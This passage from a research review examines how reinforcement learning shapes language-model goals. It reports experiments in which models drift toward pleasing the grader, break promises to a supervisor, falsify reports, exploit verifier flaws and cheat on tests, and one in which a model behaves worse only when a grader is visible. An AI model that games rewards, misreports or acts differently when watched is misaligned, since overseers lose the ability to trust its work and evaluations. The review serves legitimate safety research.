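Here $R_1$ is the share of responses with that style when the grader prefers it and the other party doesn't, and $R_2$ is the share when the preferences are reversed. A positive value means the model tends to follow the grader's preference over the other party's. A model whose style doesn't depend on either party's preference scores about zero.

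The researchers tested the method on three versions of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, one trained to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. The method usually identified the right party, but the version trained to please users appeared to favour the grader slightly on three of four tests. The researchers attribute this mainly to weak training of that version and to the original model's existing tendency to favour the grader. Small values of $\Delta$ are therefore hard to interpret, and changes in $\Delta$ are more informative.

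The researchers then tested four checkpoints from a training run of OpenAI's reasoning model o3. The run aimed to improve capabilities and included no safety training. They fine-tuned 36 copies of each checkpoint, one for each combination of three coding styles, six pairs of parties and two directions. On average across 14 coding evaluations, later checkpoints sided more strongly with the grader, whether the other party was users, OpenAI's leadership or European law. Results changed much less between checkpoints when the conflict did not involve the grader.

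That contrast makes it less likely that later checkpoints just react more strongly to any text. Learning the documents better could still have strengthened an existing preference for the grader, but the researchers examined this and several other explanations and found none adequate. The increase was clear on two of the four main evaluations and mixed on the other two.

A further test replaced coding style with honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, and could then keep the promise or break it to finish the task. In one set of documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task at all costs and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. In the other set, their preferences were swapped. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

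| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Difference | $\Delta$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points | 4.2 |

The late checkpoint already broke its promise at close to the 87% rate before it trained on any documents. Most of the difference therefore came from the documents in which the grader rewarded honesty. Those documents nearly stopped the behaviour, even though they also said the leadership preferred a finished task. The researchers found a similar pattern on a task that gave the model an incentive to falsify a report.

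These results are the most direct evidence so far that the goal a model pursues can change during reinforcement learning. But they come from a single training run, which was not repeated with another seed or compared with a run that used a different reward. Reward-seeking rose as training went on, but the results don't show which rewards or tasks caused the increase.

Højmark and colleagues partly filled that gap by comparing models before and after another group trained them to cheat on coding tests. On one coding style, the average shift towards the grader's preference was 33 points in the original gpt-oss-120b and 86 points in the version trained to cheat. For Kimi K2.5, an open model from Moonshot, the shift was 2 points before the training and 15 after.

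Such a goal may also appear only in some settings. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes an August 2026 experiment in which Qi and colleagues at Anthropic trained a version of Claude on the most flawed training environments they could find. The model cheated on graded tasks but, like the ordinary version, refused to help with a terrorist plot or to escape onto the internet. It stopped refusing when it was told in the prompt that it would be graded and a grader was clearly visible, so a safety test without a visible grader would have missed the problem.

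### Predicting which behaviours will spread

Belief tests examine a model after training. Several groups have tried to predict the outcome before training, using mathematics from population genetics. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) begins with the share $p$ of responses that show a behaviour before reinforcement learning and the behaviour's reward advantage $g$. This advantage is the behaviour's average reward minus that of the alternatives, in standard deviations.

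The behaviour's average advantage is then $(1-p)g$, and that of the alternatives is $-pg$. Each pushes the model in proportion to how often it appears, so the log-odds of the behaviour, $L = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$, change at a rate of

$$\frac{dL}{dt} \approx 2c\,g\,p(1-p)$$

where $c$ is a constant that depends on the training recipe. The equation has the same shape as the earlier calculation for competing solution styles. In the example of derivation and recall, $g$ is zero on the training problems, so the equation predicts no change. If the training set instead consisted of problems on which derivation succeeds 85% of the time and recall 20%, $g$ would be about 1.3 when the model used each strategy half the time, and derivation would spread quickly.

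For the same reward advantage, the log-odds of a behaviour that appears in 1% of responses grow only 4% as fast as those of one that appears in half. The Beam researchers found that the starting share and the reward advantage together gave better predictions than the starting share alone, with $c$ fitted to a single run. Like the earlier calculation, the equation treats the reward advantage as fixed, and it leaves out chance drift in a single run.

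A behaviour can also spread without contributing to the reward. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) applies the Price equation from evolutionary biology. In its simplest form, the equation sets the change in a trait's average level equal to the covariance between the trait and reproductive success. In reinforcement learning, the advantage takes the place of reproductive success. Suppose half of a model's responses are correct, and a certain phrase appears in 60% of the correct ones and 40% of the wrong ones. The covariance between the phrase and the reward is $0.30 - 0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.05$, so the phrase becomes more common even if it doesn't help the model answer correctly.

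The paper illustrates this with a small artificial model whose reward depends on a hidden measure of each action's quality. The researchers gave some actions a trait that did not affect the reward. Under the same reward, the trait became more common when good actions tended to have it and less common when bad ones did. If no action had the trait, it could not spread.

*Physics of RL* applies similar reasoning to reward-seeking. A trick that works in one environment is reinforced only there, whereas working out what the grader rewards can be reinforced in every environment. Suppose a run has 100 updates, and each adds 0.05 to the log-odds of any strategy it reinforces. In a single environment, a local trick and reward-seeking both gain 5, so whichever was more common at the start remains so. If the updates are spread evenly over ten environments with a different trick in each, every trick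 gains only 0.5, while reward-seeking still gains 5. The difference of 4.5 is enough for reward-seeking to overcome a starting disadvantage of about 90 to 1.

This calculation leaves out the slower growth of rare strategies, but the toy model in *Physics of RL* also implies that more varied training can make up for a lower starting probability of reward-seeking. It is less certain that real training behaves this way. Varied problems can also expose a bad strategy, as they did in Pang and Wang's experiment. The toy model predicts reward-seeking when the graders, like the problems, differ between environments but all reward attention to what they check.

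### When a faulty verifier changes the lesson

The same two quantities help explain which verifier errors do serious damage. Gupta and Joshi distinguish random errors from errors that a model can learn to trigger. Random errors are equally likely for any response, so they give no behaviour an advantage and mostly slow learning. But if a verifier accepts wrong answers that contain a particular phrase, the phrase gains an advantage of its own.

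In arithmetic experiments by Egashira and colleagues, the loss in accuracy increased with the trigger phrase's starting frequency multiplied by the advantage it gave. The "python" trigger eliminated almost all of the model's accuracy, while a verifier that accepted any response opening with "Certainly" left it at 64.3% instead of 85.6%. The model did not learn to exploit a trigger that worked only half the time, because the advantage was too small.

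Verifiers with natural flaws produce similar results. One language-model judge tended to accept responses that opened as if reasoning would follow, and after training, 94% of the model's outputs were just the words "Thought Process:". With another judge, five of ten runs on MATH collapsed, mostly into empty responses that the judge accepted. A researcher who made only one run would have had an even chance of missing the flaw.

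In a subtler case, a logic benchmark requires the model to find a general rule that sorts examples into groups, but the checker tests only whether the examples end up in the right groups. One trained model listed the correct group for each example, without finding a rule, on up to 74% of the hard tasks. The checker graded the groupings accurately, but the reward stopped matching the researchers' intention when the model found an easier way to earn it.

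Some verifier errors do little harm. In one study of programming problems with incomplete tests, training raised the flawed reward by 8.37 points but hardly changed accuracy on separate problems. A verifier's overall error rate is therefore a poor guide to the harm its errors do. It's more useful to know whether the model already produces responses that trigger the errors, and how much more reward those responses earn than genuine attempts to solve the problem.

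### Auditing the base model or the reward

If training mostly amplifies what a model already does, audits should focus mainly on the base model. A reward cannot reinforce a behaviour that never appears in the model's responses, but a common behaviour can spread even under rewards unrelated to it. Geodesic's *Toy Models of Initialisation Effects on RL Dynamics* describes a "rich-get-richer" pattern, in which the starting model shapes what training amplifies. On this view, developers can infer less about the result from the reward's definition than they usually assume.

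*RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) supports part of this argument. Its experiments trained models on a game in which the familiar action of using a key usually works, but the evidence sometimes favours switching to a hammer. When the switch made up 1 in 23 decisions in the models' earlier training text, the models learned to switch at the right times in nine of ten runs with small groups, and training closed 83% of the gap to the best possible play. When the switch was rarer, training strengthened the preference for the key, and the models played worse than before.

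The same experiments show how such an audit could mislead. In one run, the model never tried the hammer under one of the game's rules during training, yet its probability of switching under that rule rose by 93 percentage points. It evidently carried over what it had learned from the other rules. An auditor who looked at each decision separately would have predicted no improvement under that rule.

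Rare behaviours are also easy to miss. If a behaviour appears in 0.1% of responses, an auditor who reads 1,000 of them has a 37% chance of never seeing it. A training run the size of those in *Spurious Rewards* samples about 307,000 responses, so the behaviour would appear about 300 times. The behaviour of o3's early checkpoint changed only modestly with its beliefs about the grader, so an audit at that stage would have given little warning of how the later checkpoint behaved.

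The reward's definition still matters, but it has to include the training problems as well as the rule for marking them. When Pang and Wang changed only the mix of problems, the model went from using derivation about half the time on the hardest test to using it almost always. Qwen models' gains from random rewards show that a reward's definition can be a poor guide to a rise in score, but they don't show that this is true for every model or behaviour.

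A practical audit could combine the two approaches. Before training, researchers could sample responses from the base model, label the behaviours they care about, and calculate the average reward for responses with and without each one. A behaviour that is already common and earns more reward than the alternatives is likely to spread. The calculation takes little compute because it needs no training, but researchers would have to repeat it during the run, as each behaviour's frequency and average reward change while the model learns.

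### Controls that would narrow the explanations

To test what a reward taught a model, researchers should also train the model with random rewards, keeping the prompts and settings the same. Shao and colleagues recommend this spurious-reward control. If the behaviour changes by the same amount in both runs, the information in the reward did not cause the change. A difference between the runs suggests that the information did contribute, but doesn't show which feature of the correct responses the model learned.

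Researchers also need models from several families with different habits, since two Qwen models are likely to share the same ones. Ideally, at least one model would have public training data, as OLMo does, so that researchers can search the data for the source of a habit.

The number of seeds should depend on the failure researchers want to rule out. If half of all runs collapse, as happened with the judge that accepted empty responses, a set of three runs will include no collapse 12.5% of the time, and a set of five about 3% of the time. Researchers should also report every run, not only the best.

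Testing two rewards on three model families with five seeds each takes 30 runs. At the speed of Shao and colleagues' experiments, these would take about a month on a machine with eight GPUs. This is expensive for a university group, which may be why few papers include all of these controls.

The test questions should be newer than every model in the comparison, or come from a program that generates new ones. New questions rule out recall of particular answers, but they don't necessarily distinguish between two general strategies. To distinguish them, researchers need to list the strategies the model might have learned and find problems on which those strategies lead to different results.

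The example of derivation and recall shows how much such a test can reveal. If derivation succeeds on 85% of the new problems and recall on 20%, a model that scores $m$ percent uses derivation for a share

$$s = \frac{m-20}{85-20}$$

of them. A score of 60% implies a share of 62%. With 100 problems, the standard error of the score is about 5 points, which makes the estimated share uncertain by about 8 points. That is accurate enough to tell a model that mostly derives its answers from one that mostly recalls them, and a thousand more training problems would not have told them apart.

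Researchers rarely know the success rate of each strategy in advance. They can estimate it by prompting the model to use one strategy at a time, or by labelling its responses as Pang and Wang did. Neither method works well for goals, which a model may not mention in its reasoning. Changing the model's beliefs, as Højmark and colleagues did, suits goals better, provided that the model has absorbed the new beliefs and recalls them during the test. In some of their coding environments the model seldom recalled them, so a small effect could mean either that it ignored the grader or that it did not recall the documents.
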